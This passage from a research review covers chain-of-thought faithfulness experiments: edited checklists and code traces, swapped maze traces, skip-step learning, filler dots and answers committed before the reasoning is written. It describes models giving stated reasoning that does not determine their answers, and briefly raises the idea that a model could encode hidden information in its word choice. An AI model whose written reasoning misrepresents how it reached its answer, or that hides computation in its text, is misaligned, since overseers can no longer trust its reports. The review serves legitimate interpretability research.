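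Replacing the chain with one that supports a different answer can reveal an influence that removing the chain would miss. A model that uses its proof about hawks as one of two routes to an answer may still answer False when the proof is removed, but answer Unknown when the proof is replaced with one that ends in Unknown. This shows that the chain can influence the answer. But the replacement also creates a conflict between the two routes, so the result shows which route determines the answer when they disagree, not how much each contributed when they agreed.

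Probabilities can reveal effects too small to change the model's answer. If the model gives False a probability of 95 percent with the proof and 80 percent without it, the proof made a difference even though the most likely answer stayed the same. Ley and colleagues' version of early answering and the measurements in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* have this advantage.

A changed answer is better evidence about whether the answer depends on the chain than an unchanged one. If a relevant edit changes the answer in the way the new text implies, the answer depended on that part of the chain, at least under the conditions of the test. If the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored the chain, corrected the edit or reached the answer another way. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say how much weight each test deserves, because they have no independent way to observe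 a model's reasoning.

None of these experiments required the models to reason in formal notation, and the models wrote in ordinary language, with equations or code where a problem needed them. *RFEval* includes logic questions from PrOntoQA, so its subject matter is the closest to symbolic chain-of-thought, but its results don't show whether a model would depend more on its chain if it wrote the same reasoning in formulas.

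## Does the answer change when a structured chain is edited?

Editing a structured chain sometimes changes the answer, but less reliably than the agreement between models' own chains and answers would suggest. Edits to prose chains are hard to score because it is seldom clear what the new answer should be. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov et al., 2026) avoids this difficulty by using tasks in which a fixed rule determines the answer from the intermediate text.

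In each task, the model fills in a structure, such as a checklist, before it gives its answer. Developers use such structures partly because they expect that correcting an entry will change the decision. If M is the structure and C is the rule that determines the answer from it, the answer should be C(M). If an experimenter replaces M with an edited structure, M*, the answer should become C(M*).

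| Task | Input | Structure | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | A student's answer to a chemistry question | A checklist of grading points, each True or False | Count the Trues |
| AVeriTeC | A factual claim, with questions and explanations | A True or False for each question | Convert the checklist to Supported or Refuted |
| TabFact | A table and a claim about it | A query in a small formal language | Run the query |
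| CRUXEval | A short Python function and an input | The value of each variable, line by line | Work out what the function returns |

### A grade that should fall by one

In one RiceChem problem, a student explains why each further electron is harder to remove from a silicon atom. The checklist has eight items, such as whether the student mentions the falling repulsion between electrons. Qwen-3 8B marked seven items True and gave a grade of 7. Somov and colleagues changed one True to False, left the question and the student's answer unchanged, and had the model give the grade again. The model gave 6, the correct grade for six True items.

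This is a *local edit*, which corrupts a structure that the model got right. When the model gets the structure wrong, Somov and colleagues make a *correction* instead, replacing it with the right one. They then calculate two scores:

- **Agreement before the edit** is the share of cases in which the model's first answer equals C(M), where M is the structure it wrote.
- **Agreement both before and after** is the share in which this is true and the model's second answer also equals C(M*).

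The silicon example counts towards both scores. The gap between them is the share of cases where the answer matched the model's own structure but not the edited one. Neither score depends on whether the answer is correct, so a model can score well by following a bad checklist.

The paper's example of a correction contains a mistake. Qwen-3 8B gave another student a 6, then correctly changed the grade to 2 when given the right checklist, which had two True items. Somov and colleagues write that the model's original checklist supported the 6, but only four of its items were True. Because the first grade didn't match the model's own checklist, the case shouldn't count towards either score.

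### Results for 12 models

Somov and colleagues tested 12 open models from the Qwen, Llama, Falcon and Gemma families, with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters and thinking turned off. They placed the edited structure at the start of the model's reply, and the model had to continue with only the answer. In *RFEval*, by contrast, the model could explain why it rejected an inserted argument.

On three of the tasks, the average gap was roughly 20 points. It was smaller on TabFact, where many models' answers rarely matched their own queries to begin with. These are the results for the largest model, Qwen3-235B, in percent:

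| Task | Agreement before | Agreement after | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 83 | 83 | 70 |
| AVeriTeC | 45 | 12 | 10 |
| TabFact | 66 | 77 | 56 |
| CRUXEval | 74 | 16 | 15 |

The model's answers usually matched its own code traces, but after an edit, they matched the edited trace only 16 percent of the time. On RiceChem, the model agreed with the checklist equally often before and after the edit, but there was still a 13-point gap because it didn't always agree on the same problems both times.

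A gap can therefore come from ordinary mistakes. Suppose a model always uses its checklist but miscounts one time in five, at random. Its answer will agree with the checklist 80 percent of the time before the edit and 80 percent after it, but only 64 percent of the time both before and after, which is a 16-point gap even though the model took no shortcut. On RiceChem, the 12 models' average agreement was 63 percent before the edit, 58 percent after it and 46 percent both before and after. Most of the 18-point gap could be this kind of noise. On AVeriTeC, average agreement fell from 70 percent before the edit to 55 percent after it, which is better evidence that the edit itself made a difference.

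Some low scores may also reflect unreadable output. When Somov and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B their strongest instructions to follow the AVeriTeC checklist, its agreement dropped to 1 percent even before any edit, and its accuracy dropped to zero. Random guessing between "Supported" and "Refuted" would do much better, so the scoring program probably couldn't parse most of the replies.

### Is applying the rule too hard?

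Somov and colleagues conclude that the gap exists largely because models have trouble carrying out C. Their main evidence is an experiment with eight models in which a program carried out C instead. On RiceChem, for example, the model filled in the checklist and copied its entries into a call to a scoring tool. After an edit, the model passed the test if it copied the edited entries.

This nearly closed the gap, which fell to 3 points or less on AVeriTeC and 4 or less on TabFact. On RiceChem, the gap was at most 2 points for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but it remained 26 points for Gemma-2 2B and 18 for Falcon-3 3B.

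The result is useful for building such a system, but it doesn't establish why the gap existed. The tool replaces the hard part of the task with copying, which removes both the calculation and the opportunity for a shortcut. A model that could count but had been grading the student's answer directly would also pass with the tool, because it would no longer choose the grade.

The tool also did not make the answers more accurate. Average accuracy across the models barely changed on RiceChem, from 28 percent without the tool to 29 percent with it, but fell from 59 to 50 percent on AVeriTeC and from 49 to 28 percent on TabFact. As with LINC, tying the answer to a formal structure lowers accuracy when the structure is often wrong.

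The second piece of evidence is that stronger instructions helped little. One version of the prompt warned that someone might have altered the structure and told the model to follow the structure over the input if the two conflicted. Another called the structure "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH". Between the ordinary prompt and the most forceful one, average agreement both before and after the edit rose from 34 to 36 percent on RiceChem and from 27 to 32 percent on AVeriTeC, but fell from 14 to 13 percent on TabFact.

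However, these averages cover only eight models, none with more than 8 billion parameters. Several larger models responded much more to prompting. On AVeriTeC, the most forceful prompt raised the score from 50 to 76 percent for Qwen-3 32B, from 46 to 65 for Qwen-3 14B and from 59 to 75 for Llama-3.1 70B. On RiceChem, Qwen3-235B's score rose from 70 to 86 percent. For these models, part of the problem seems to have been that the ordinary prompt didn't specify which source to follow.

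The AVeriTeC figures need some caution, because the paper lists a gap of 63 points for Qwen-3 8B without the tool in its tool experiment, but its model-by-model results imply 41. Somov and colleagues also suggest that models tend to keep a verdict on a factual claim once they have chosen it. If so, calculation errors aren't the main reason they fail on this task.

### Training a model to follow the structure

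Somov and colleagues also trained two models with direct preference optimization, a method that uses pairs of replies to the same prompt. Training raises the ratio of the preferred reply's probability to the rejected reply's, relative to that ratio in the original model. They describe the improvement as substantial, but it was uneven.

On RiceChem, training raised Qwen-3 8B's agreement both before and after the edit from 52 to 73 percent, while Llama-3.1 8B improved only from 27 to 29 percent. Qwen also improved from 19 to 26 percent on TabFact and from 30 to 37 percent on CRUXEval.

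AVeriTeC is the most revealing case. After training, Qwen answered 92 percent of the questions correctly, and its answers agreed with its own unedited checklists 93 percent of the time. But they agreed both before and after an edit only 29 percent of the time. Someone who looked only at unedited outputs would not have seen that changing a checklist often failed to change the answer.

### When the code contradicts the trace

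Difficulty with the rule is an unlikely explanation for Qwen3-235B's result on code. One of the paper's examples is about as simple as these problems get:

```
def f(x):
    y = x + 1
    return y * 2
```

For f(3), the trace records that x is 3 and y is 4, so the function returns 8. Somov and colleagues change the trace to say that y is 7. Under the experiment's rules, the answer should then be 14. The model predicts the correct output for 71 percent of the CRUXEval programs, so it can presumably double 7. Somov and colleagues interpret the failure here as active bypass, meaning that the model answers from the code instead of the trace. The causes of failure seem likely to differ between tasks. If they don't, this interpretation is hard to reconcile with calling the gap largely computational.

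But f(3) does return 8. The prompt asks for the function's return value, and comparing the edited trace with the code shows that the trace is wrong, so ignoring it may be good reasoning. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) treat the same behaviour as a strength in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* They inserted wrong steps, false facts and irrelevant text into the chains of nine reasoning models, and counted a model as robust if it still reached the right answer in most of its attempts, which the models usually did.

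Three findings bear on whether Qwen3-235B was sensibly rejecting a bad trace. First, telling the model to trust the trace made no difference. Its agreement after the edit was 16 percent with the ordinary prompt, 17 percent with the warning and 15 percent with the most forceful version. If the model had understood that it was supposed to follow the trace and had been able to, its agreement should have risen, as it did on RiceChem.

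Another is that the models followed corrupting edits *more* often than corrections. If they failed to follow edits only because the edited structure contradicted the input, they should have followed corrections more often, since a corrected structure fits the input. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because Somov and colleagues could make corrections only where the model had got the structure wrong, and these were probably harder problems. The model may have misread the input the same way twice and answered from its own reading instead of the correction.

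It is also doubtful that models notice the edits. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* that reasoning models had only slight success detecting changes to their chains and had trouble identifying what had changed. They detected changes to other models' chains about as well as changes to their own. A model could still get the right answer from the code without noticing that the trace didn't match.

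Whatever the reason, the edited trace didn't determine the answer in most of these cases. The model has a shortcut from the code to the answer, even if it gives the right result. The model may still have used its original, unedited traces, because the trace and the shortcut may both have led to 8.

On AVeriTeC, models may have done better by taking a shortcut. The 11 models tested without a checklist averaged 82 percent accuracy, while the same models averaged 61 percent with one.

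### From checklists to proofs

Counting the Trues on a checklist is very different from proving a theorem. TabFact's queries and CRUXEval's traces are closer to symbolic chain-of-thought than a checklist is, because they have a formal meaning, but neither is a logical proof that cites rules of inference for each step.

An experimenter could apply the same test to SymbCoT, with a theorem prover as C. In the hawk puzzle, the experimenter could delete ∃x (Bird(x) ∧ Hawk(x)) from the model's formulas, which would change the right answer from False to Unknown. If the model still answered False, it would fail the test.

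However, SymbCoT also gives the model the original English, which would still include the premise that some birds are hawks. A model that used this premise to restore the formula would be doing what Xu and colleagues intended. This repair and a shortcut would get the same score unless the experimenter also deleted the English sentence or checked whether the model openly restored the formula before using it.

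### Steps that the model does follow

Models follow edited steps much more often in some other structured tasks. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave Qwen3-4B lists of facts about invented names and questions that required two to six lookups. In a made-up example, Dax's friend is Blick, Blick's rival is Wug, and Toma's rival is Fep. Asked for the rival of Dax's friend, the model should write "Step 1: Blick", then "Step 2: Wug", and answer Wug. If an experimenter changes the first step to Toma, a model that follows the edit should answer Fep.

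The model gave the answer implied by the edit in 88.2 percent of 873 cases, even though the edited step contradicted the facts in the prompt. This is possibly because it kept writing steps after the edit, and each needed only the name from the previous step. On CRUXEval, the model had to answer immediately after the edited trace, with the complete code available.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also changed the model's activations without changing its text. They ran the model on a version of the problem in which the first step was Toma, recorded its activations at that name, and inserted them into the original run where the model had written Blick. At the eighth of the model's 36 layers, this changed the answer to Fep, or its equivalent, in 76.9 percent of cases. Inserting the same activations at a random position did so in 11.3 percent.

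They conclude that editing text overstates how far answers causally depend on the stated steps. The difference was largest on the easiest problems, at 20 points for problems with two lookups and 7 points for those with six. But the activation experiment may underestimate this dependence, because the word "Blick" remains in the text and replacing its activations at one layer may not remove all the information the model can get from it. The experiment mainly adds evidence about how information moves through the model.

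The smaller Qwen3-1.7B was less dependable. Inserting activations produced the expected answer 68.4 percent of the time with two lookups but only 29.7 percent with six. The success rate was 9 to 19 percentage points higher throughout when the text was edited instead. A written step may therefore have less effect on a weak model's answer in longer problems, where a reader is more likely to want the working.

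### Search traces from the wrong maze

Training a model on chains about the wrong problem is a more radical way to test whether the content of a chain matters. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) did this in *Beyond Semantics* with mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. They trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch, so the models had no earlier knowledge of English or mazes.

The traces came from A*, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest path. For each cell, it adds the number of steps taken from the start, g, to an estimate of the distance left, h, and explores the cell with the lowest total first. In these mazes, h is the horizontal distance to the goal plus the vertical distance. If the start is (1, 3) and the goal is (2, 5), the start has g = 0 and h = 1 + 2 = 3. If the neighbouring cell (1, 4) is free, it has g = 1 and h = 2, so the trace records

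```
create 1 4 c1 c2
```

The algorithm writes a "create" line when it adds a cell to its list of places to explore, and a "close" line when it removes a cell from the list to explore it. Valmeekam and colleagues wrote a program that replays a trace and rejects it at the first illegal move, such as entering a wall or closing a cell that isn't on the list. The program let them check a trace's validity exactly, without interpreting any English.

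Some models were trained on correct traces and others on *swapped* ones, which were valid traces from different mazes. Each training set had 500,000 mazes, and the final answer was always the correct path. One type of maze had corridors without loops, and the other had randomly placed walls. The table gives the percentage of new mazes for which the model wrote a path that reached the goal.

| Training mazes | Training traces | Corridor mazes | Scattered walls |
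|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors | None | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| Corridors | Correct | 79.9 | 0.0 |
| Corridors | Swapped | 83.3 | 0.2 |
| Scattered walls | Correct | 40.8 | 56.2 |
| Scattered walls | Swapped | 45.8 | 89.1 |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace for the maze they were solving, but they found more paths than the models trained on correct traces, and far more than the model trained without traces. Their advantage on mazes with scattered walls persisted when Valmeekam and colleagues changed the random starting weights, and when they shuffled the traces differently. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* reports a similar effect of swapped chains on school-style mathematics.

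A swapped model must work out its path from the maze itself, because its trace describes a different maze. The trace may still help, since writing it gives the model more steps of computation, and training on traces may help in ways unrelated to their meaning. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the trace tokens act as a helpful addition to the prompt. They didn't edit traces at test time, so their experiment can't show how changing a trace would affect a model's path.

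The models trained on *correct* traces are closer to symbolic chain-of-thought. On corridor mazes, 97.7 percent of the correct paths had valid traces. In another experiment, which used fewer training mazes, this share fell as the mazes became harder, from 87.9 percent at the training difficulty to 51.8 percent on the hardest group. About half of the correct paths in that group therefore followed a trace with an error.

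In other cases, the trace was legal but the final path differed from the one found in the trace. This was the first error in 8.2 percent of all outputs from the model trained on corridors, and in about 16 percent of its outputs with no earlier error in the trace. Some of these may have been copying mistakes, but in each case a valid formal chain didn't determine the answer that followed it.

Further training that rewarded correct answers, whether or not the traces were valid, made one of the models less likely to produce a valid trace with a correct answer. For the model trained on scattered walls with correct traces, accuracy on corridor mazes rose from 40.8 to 63.7 percent, but the share of its correct paths that had valid traces fell from 89.0 to 52.1 percent. The model trained on corridors improved from 79.9 to 89.6 percent, and its traces remained valid.

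Valmeekam and colleagues also ran the experiment on Qwen3-8B, a pretrained language model, with the A* traces written as English sentences. They consider the results largely consistent with the others, but the comparison with answer-only training suggests otherwise. On mazes with long corridors, which differed from those in training, the model found 99.3 percent of the paths after training on correct traces, 76.6 percent after training on swapped traces and 78.2 percent after training on answers alone. On cave-like mazes, training on answers alone worked best, at 61.5 percent, compared with 53.4 percent for correct traces and 38.1 percent for swapped ones. For this pretrained model, it mattered whether the traces were about the right maze, but training on correct traces was not always better than training on answers alone.

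## Why would a model write a sound chain and not use it?

When a language model produces its answer, it can attend to the question as well as the chain, and the question alone may be enough to answer from. In LINC, the prover receives only the formulas, so the answer has to come from them. A model using SymbCoT has the English, the formulas and its deductions in its context, and its architecture doesn't force it to use the deductions. Ordinary training doesn't either, because it raises the probability of the right answer by any method that works, including one that ignores the proof.

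### Learning to skip a step

In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong watched models acquire such a route. They trained small transformers, most with three layers, on two million lines of arithmetic like this one:

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The arithmetic is modulo 97, so the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again, which makes 18 − 19 equal 96 instead of −1. The first expression is the question, x, the second is a one-step chain, T, and the last number is the answer.

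The study defines two extreme ways of answering. In *stepwise reasoning*, the model works out the expression in T, regardless of x. In *skip-step reasoning*, it works out x without using T. Both give 96 here, but replacing the 18 in T with 50 distinguishes them. A stepwise model will then answer 50 − 19 = 31, while a skip-step model will still answer 96.

Wang, Alazali and Zhong deliberately added errors to the training data. They replaced a number in the question with a random one in a fraction ε₁ of the lines, and the first number of the chain in a fraction ε₂, but always kept the answer to the original problem. If ε₁ is 0.01 and ε₂ is 0.1, a model can get about 99 percent of the answers right by relying on the question but only about 90 percent by relying on the chain, so it does better to ignore the chain.

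The trained models used the chain only when it contained few errors. Replacing the number in the chain nearly always changed the answer until ε₂ reached a threshold, above which the share of unchanged answers rose steeply. The threshold depends on how many errors the questions contain. At low noise, the threshold was higher than ε₁, so some models kept using the chain even though they could have done slightly better without it.

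Wang, Alazali and Zhong attribute this to *simplicity bias*, a tendency of training to find simple rules before complicated ones. Working out 18 − 19 takes one operation, while 2 × 9 − 19 takes two. With no errors in the data, either rule would fit perfectly, and the model learned the simpler one. When the researchers made the questions harder by adding an operation, the chains had to contain more errors before models began to skip them.

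They also swapped the two expressions, so that 18 − 19 came first and 2 × 9 − 19 came between it and the answer. The model still answered from 18 − 19, skipping the step in the middle. It was using whichever expression was easier in both orders, and in the original order that happened to be the chain.

The way a model answers also changes during training. With ε₁ = 0.01 and ε₂ = 0.1, the modes appeared in this order:

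| Mode | Accuracy | Response when 18 becomes 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise | About 90% | 31 |
| Mixed | About 90% | Nearly equal probability for all 97 numbers |
| Skip-step | About 99% | 96 |

Before any of these, in roughly the first 1,000 of 62,500 training steps, the model learned where to put the operators and arrows. In the mixed mode, it gives a confident answer only if the question and the chain agree. The study interprets this as a primitive form of self-checking. When ε₁ and ε₂ were both 0.1, the model stayed in the mixed mode and responded to disagreements by spreading its probability over 97 numbers, though it would have done better to divide it between the two candidate answers.

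When the questions contained more errors than the chains, the model stayed stepwise. Longer training generally made skipping more likely, but the timing of the changes and even the final mode varied with the random seed. A five-layer model went through the early modes much faster than a three-layer one and also ended up skipping.

Another experiment is less convincing. It used problems of the form (a − b) × c modulo 38 and tested for skipping when c was 0, 2 or 19, on the theory that these values make the answer easier to guess. Changing the chain often left the answer to these problems the same, but that is poor evidence of a shortcut. If c is 0, the answer is 0 whatever number the chain contains, and if c is 19, a random replacement gives the same answer half the time. If the three values are equally common, even a model that followed every step would keep its answer in about half of these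 problems.

These models are tiny, and nobody knows the corresponding thresholds for a large one. But the condition that led them to skip the chain, right answers following faulty chains, can also arise in practice. The way QuaSAR's training solutions were filtered allowed it, and the swapped maze traces are an extreme case.

### Problems too long for one pass

A model can write a chain and not use it only if it can find the answer some other way. A transformer passes information through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. It can do many operations in parallel within each layer, but the number it can do in sequence does not grow with the length of the problem.

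*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) calculates how much a chain adds to what a transformer can solve. Without a chain, a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class solvable by circuits whose depth stays fixed as the input grows. Tracking the order of five cups through a long series of shuffles is probably outside this class. For an input of length n, a chain of about log n tokens adds little. With about n tokens, a transformer can track the cups, because it can simulate any finite-state machine, which reads its input one symbol at a time and remembers which of a fixed set of states it is in. With chains of any polynomial length, such as n² or n³, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time.

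ProofWriter's puzzles resemble Horn-clause satisfiability, one of the hardest problems in P. The problem is to decide whether a set of facts and rules of the form "if A and B, then C" can all be true together. The rule that Anne is white if she is furry and quiet has this form. A model can apply it only after establishing that Anne is furry, which depends on her being young, and so on back to the given facts.

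*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reaches a similar result by a different method. It shows that a transformer of fixed depth can compute anything a logic circuit with T gates can, if it writes a chain of T steps. In its experiments, chains greatly improved accuracy on tasks such as combining permutations and squaring a number repeatedly, especially for models with few layers.

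The best reason to expect models to use their chains is that when a problem needs more consecutive steps than one pass allows, a model that solves it reliably must be getting help from the text it writes. This argument relies on the unproven conjecture that P is larger than TC⁰. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) still describes the complexity classes that chains make available as only "believed" to be more powerful. Few complexity theorists expect the conjecture to be false, so this is a minor worry.

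A bigger problem is that the theorems concern a fixed model and ever longer inputs, while most test puzzles are short. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models carry out multi-step reasoning, describes a small transformer that had learned to find paths through trees by climbing one level per layer. At that rate, the five steps of a typical PrOntoQA question would take five layers, and Qwen3-4B, which Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane tested, has 36. Such a model might need its chain for a 40-step proof but not for the short proofs researchers usually test it on.

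### Dots that carry a computation

The text of a chain may not describe the model's reasoning, even when the model needs the chain to reach its answer. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a four-layer transformer on 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three items in a list add up to zero. Each item is a row of digits, and the model adds each column separately and keeps only the last digit of each sum. For the list 05, 75, 22 and 13, the answer is True because the last three items add up to 00.

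On lists of 12 items, models that had to answer immediately were right 66 percent of the time, while models that first received a row of dots were right every time. The dots were the same for every problem, so a reader could learn nothing from them, but the models used their internal activity at each dot to work on part of the problem.

According to the theory, dots let a model do more work in parallel but don't give it more consecutive steps. A model that writes "18" can read that result back at its first layer and do another full pass of work on it, whereas a dot contains no result to read back. Even a polynomial number of dots therefore doesn't let a transformer solve problems outside TC⁰, so Pan, Liang and colleagues are mistaken when they cite this experiment as evidence that meaningless tokens provide extra computational depth.

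Within TC⁰, the extra dots can help a model check statements in first-order logic. For a statement with k nested quantifiers about n objects, a model could use nᵏ dots, one for each combination of objects. 3SUM has this form, with three "there exists" quantifiers.

Models had difficulty learning to use the dots. Pfau and colleagues got their result by training on a mixture of dots and written chains that listed the sums of pairs, which the model can calculate in any order. Training on dots alone didn't help, and neither did training on chains in which later steps depended on earlier ones. This difficulty may be why the models in Wei's and Lanham's experiments gained nothing from dots.

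Some large models now gain from filler dots without special training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, gave DeepSeek V3 small systems of equations. If ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, for example, what is 3da − 79? The model has to compute 102, 81, 243 and finally 164. It answered 31 percent of such questions correctly with no written working and 61 percent when dots were added between the question and the answer. They could read the intermediate values at the dots by converting the model's internal states into words and numbers. When they copied the states at the dots from one problem into another, the model's answer to the second problem changed in 35 percent of cases, but it became the first problem's answer in only 6 percent.

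They made the same readings while the model wrote its working out, and these results suggest that it used the chain. Each intermediate value appeared in the readings just before the model wrote it. If the model had solved the whole problem first and then composed an explanation, we would expect the later values to appear long before it wrote them.

When a problem really needs many consecutive steps, the written tokens have to carry information from one step to the next, which dots can't do. But the theorems don't require the tokens to carry it in their ordinary meaning, so a model could in principle use its choice of words as a code. Lanham and colleagues found no sign of this when they reworded chains, but they tested a model from 2023.

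### Two routes at once

Studies of models' internal activity suggest that a model can use its chain and bypass it at the same time. Pan, Liang and colleagues report that some attention heads, the parts of a transformer that fetch information from earlier text, read the last written step to produce the next one, so the chain works as external memory. They also describe an experiment that found a "functional rift" in a language model. The model followed the written steps while also computing an answer directly from the question, and the two processes merged in its later layers.

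If an experimenter edits the chain so that the two routes disagree, the answer depends on which route is stronger. In the modular arithmetic study, a route's strength depended on how reliable it had been in training and how simple it was. Using a long formal proof may be both less reliable and more complicated than using a cue in the question, such as the word "never", that usually indicates the right answer.

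The survey also mentions models that track the state of a problem correctly even when some written steps are wrong or missing. This makes the models more accurate but their chains a less dependable guide to their answers.

### When the answer settles

A model might use the beginning of a chain and not the end. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, claim that chains have a "reasoning horizon" at 70 to 85 percent of their length, after which further steps have little effect or make the answer worse. They corrupted one step at a time, deleted everything after it and measured how far the model's preference for the right answer fell. If m is the gap between the model's score for the right answer and its score for the best alternative, the measure is

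(m with the full chain − m with the corrupted chain) / |m with the full chain| × 100.

The horizon is the step where this figure is highest on average. Every set of figures has a highest value, so a peak alone doesn't support the claim, and the reported peaks don't fit it well. Only three of the nine combinations of model and task peak between 70 and 85 percent. On PrOntoQA, two of the three models peak at the last of 16 steps, which leaves no steps beyond the horizon.

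Gemma-2 9B gave the strangest result. It answered 99 percent of the PrOntoQA questions correctly, but its preference for the right answer grew by about half when the chain contained a corrupted step. Ye and colleagues conclude that the chain was a rationalization of an answer the model had already computed. They may be right, but the corrupted chains were also shorter, and deleting steps may itself have made the model more confident. The large change in confidence also shows that the text influenced the model, though not in the way its content would suggest.

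Scalena, Candussio and colleagues provide better evidence in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026). They gave three reasoning models problems from mathematics, science and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, then cut off each chain after every sentence and asked for an answer each time. Confidence in the final answer usually jumped at one sentence and then stayed high. The jump often came after only 13 to 23 percent of the chain for Gemma 4 26B, and after 43 to 68 percent for gpt-oss-20b.

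Scalena and colleagues then altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition mathematics problems. When they removed everything after the jump and changed a fifth of the numbers before it, the model kept its answer 61 percent of the time. When they left the whole chain in place and changed a fifth of the numbers after the jump, it kept its answer 95 percent of the time. The later text often contained phrases that suggest doubt or rechecking, but the rechecking seldom affected the answer. It did have some effect, since changing half of the later numbers altered 28 percent of the answers. They excluded from the study chains that the model didn't need, so the results show which part of a useful chain affects the answer, not how often chains are useful.

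Whether a model uses its chain seems to depend on the problem's difficulty. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that when a question mainly required recalling a fact, a small classifier could often predict DeepSeek-R1's final answer from its activations near the start of its thinking. On hard science questions, the answer became predictable from the activations at about the same rate as the written reasoning revealed it. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS 120B. This is roughly what we would expect if models rely on chains mainly for problems they can't solve in one pass.

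Models make some decisions before they write any reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes use a model's activations to predict whether it would use a tool before its chain began. Altering those activations reversed the decision in 7 to 79 percent of cases, depending on the model and test, and the model often justified the new decision in its chain.

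### Formal proofs written after the thinking

A reasoning model adds another complication. If someone asks DeepSeek-R1 for a proof in first-order logic, it thinks at length, normally in ordinary language, and then writes the formulas in its reply. With D for the thinking, the probability of the whole output is

P(D, T, A | x) = P(D | x) × P(T | x, D) × P(A | x, D, T).

The model can now take its answer from its thinking, D, or from the question, instead of from the formal chain T. If D already ends with "so the statement is False", the model can copy that answer, and the proof may only be a record of work the model has already finished. Somov and colleagues avoided this in *Breaking the Chain* by turning thinking off.

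In *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) studied how a model's thinking, which they call a draft, affects what the model writes next. They gave six open models multiple-choice questions with drafts whose conclusions they had changed. Some drafts only asserted that a different option was correct, while others gave a plausible argument for it. The model then either answered immediately or wrote an explanation first.

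In one case about a percentage of people in Tunisia, the draft ended with B as the answer. The model answered B when it had to reply at once, but when it wrote an explanation, it argued that B's figure didn't fit the data and answered A.

On hard science questions, writing the explanation changed the answer in about 30 percent of cases for four of the models, 16 percent for QwQ-32B and 51 percent for the smallest model. The text after the thinking therefore doesn't always just report the thinking. However, these drafts contradicted themselves, because the new conclusion didn't follow from the earlier reasoning. That gives a model more reason to reconsider than a draft it wrote normally would, so the rates are probably higher than in ordinary use.

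The models' answers often differed from the new conclusion. QwQ-32B's answer matched it in only 20 percent of cases on the science questions and 13 percent on simple factual ones. Reinforcement learning seems to have strengthened this tendency. OR1, a version of R1-32B with further reinforcement learning, matched the conclusion in 30 percent of cases on the science questions, compared with 41 percent for R1-32B, and 50 percent on the factual ones, compared with 82 percent. Xiong and colleagues point out that ignoring a wrong conclusion can make a model more accurate, especially if the draft contains correct results elsewhere.

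The thinking isn't a fully dependable record either. In another test, Xiong and colleagues inserted misleading steps into the drafts, such as a list of answer options with the letters shifted. A model passed if it explicitly corrected the step and kept its conclusion, or accepted the step and changed its conclusion to match. On the science questions, average pass rates ranged from 46 to 58 percent.

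None of these questions called for a formal proof, and the explanations were in prose. A proof might involve less new reasoning than an explanation if the model has already found the argument, or more if translating the argument into formulas exposes a gap.

To find out, an experimenter would have to edit the thinking and the proof separately. Suppose a reasoning model reaches the answer False for the hawk puzzle during its thinking and then writes the six-line proof. If it still answers False after someone deletes from the proof the premise that some birds are hawks, the answer may have come from the question or from the thinking. If it came from the thinking, the answer depends on a written chain, but not on the formal proof.

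## Can training or program execution tie the answer to the chain?

The surest way to make an answer depend on a formal chain is to have a program compute the answer from the chain, so that the model never chooses it. Developers can also let the model choose the answer and reward it during training when the answer matches what its chain implies, but this is a much less reliable way to make the answer depend on the chain.

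### Running the chain as a program

Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, divided the work between a language model and an ordinary program. The model translates the question into a chain that mixes English comments with code, and a program such as a Python interpreter runs the code to get the answer. One question is about a car park with 3 cars, where 2 more arrive. The model breaks it into smaller questions, such as how many cars arrive, and writes code for each. Without the comments, the code is roughly

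```
cars_at_start = 3
cars_arriving = 2
answer = cars_at_start + cars_arriving
```

If someone changes the 2 to a 6, the interpreter returns 9. In the notation of the first section, x is the question, T the chain and A the answer. If E(T) is the result of running the code in T, then

P(A | x, T) = 1 if A = E(T), and 0 otherwise.

Once the code T is fixed, the question x has no further effect on the answer. This rules out a shortcut from the question to the answer that bypasses the chain.

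Pan and colleagues' system ties answers to formulas in the same way. In one of their examples, Karen binge-watches every popular Netflix show, and she downloads a Netflix show if and only if she binge-watches it. *Black Mirror* is a Netflix show that she hasn't downloaded, and the question is whether it is popular. Prover9 can derive from GPT-4's translation that Karen doesn't binge-watch *Black Mirror*, so it isn't popular, and the answer is False. If we delete the formula ¬Download(karen, blackMirror), the answer has to change to Unknown, so a system like this automatically passes the edit test from *Breaking the Chain*.

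It also can't reason towards one answer and then give another. *LINC* describes an ordinary chain of thought in which GPT-4 found "no evidence" in the premises that platypuses are reptiles. That supports the answer Uncertain, but GPT-4 answered False.

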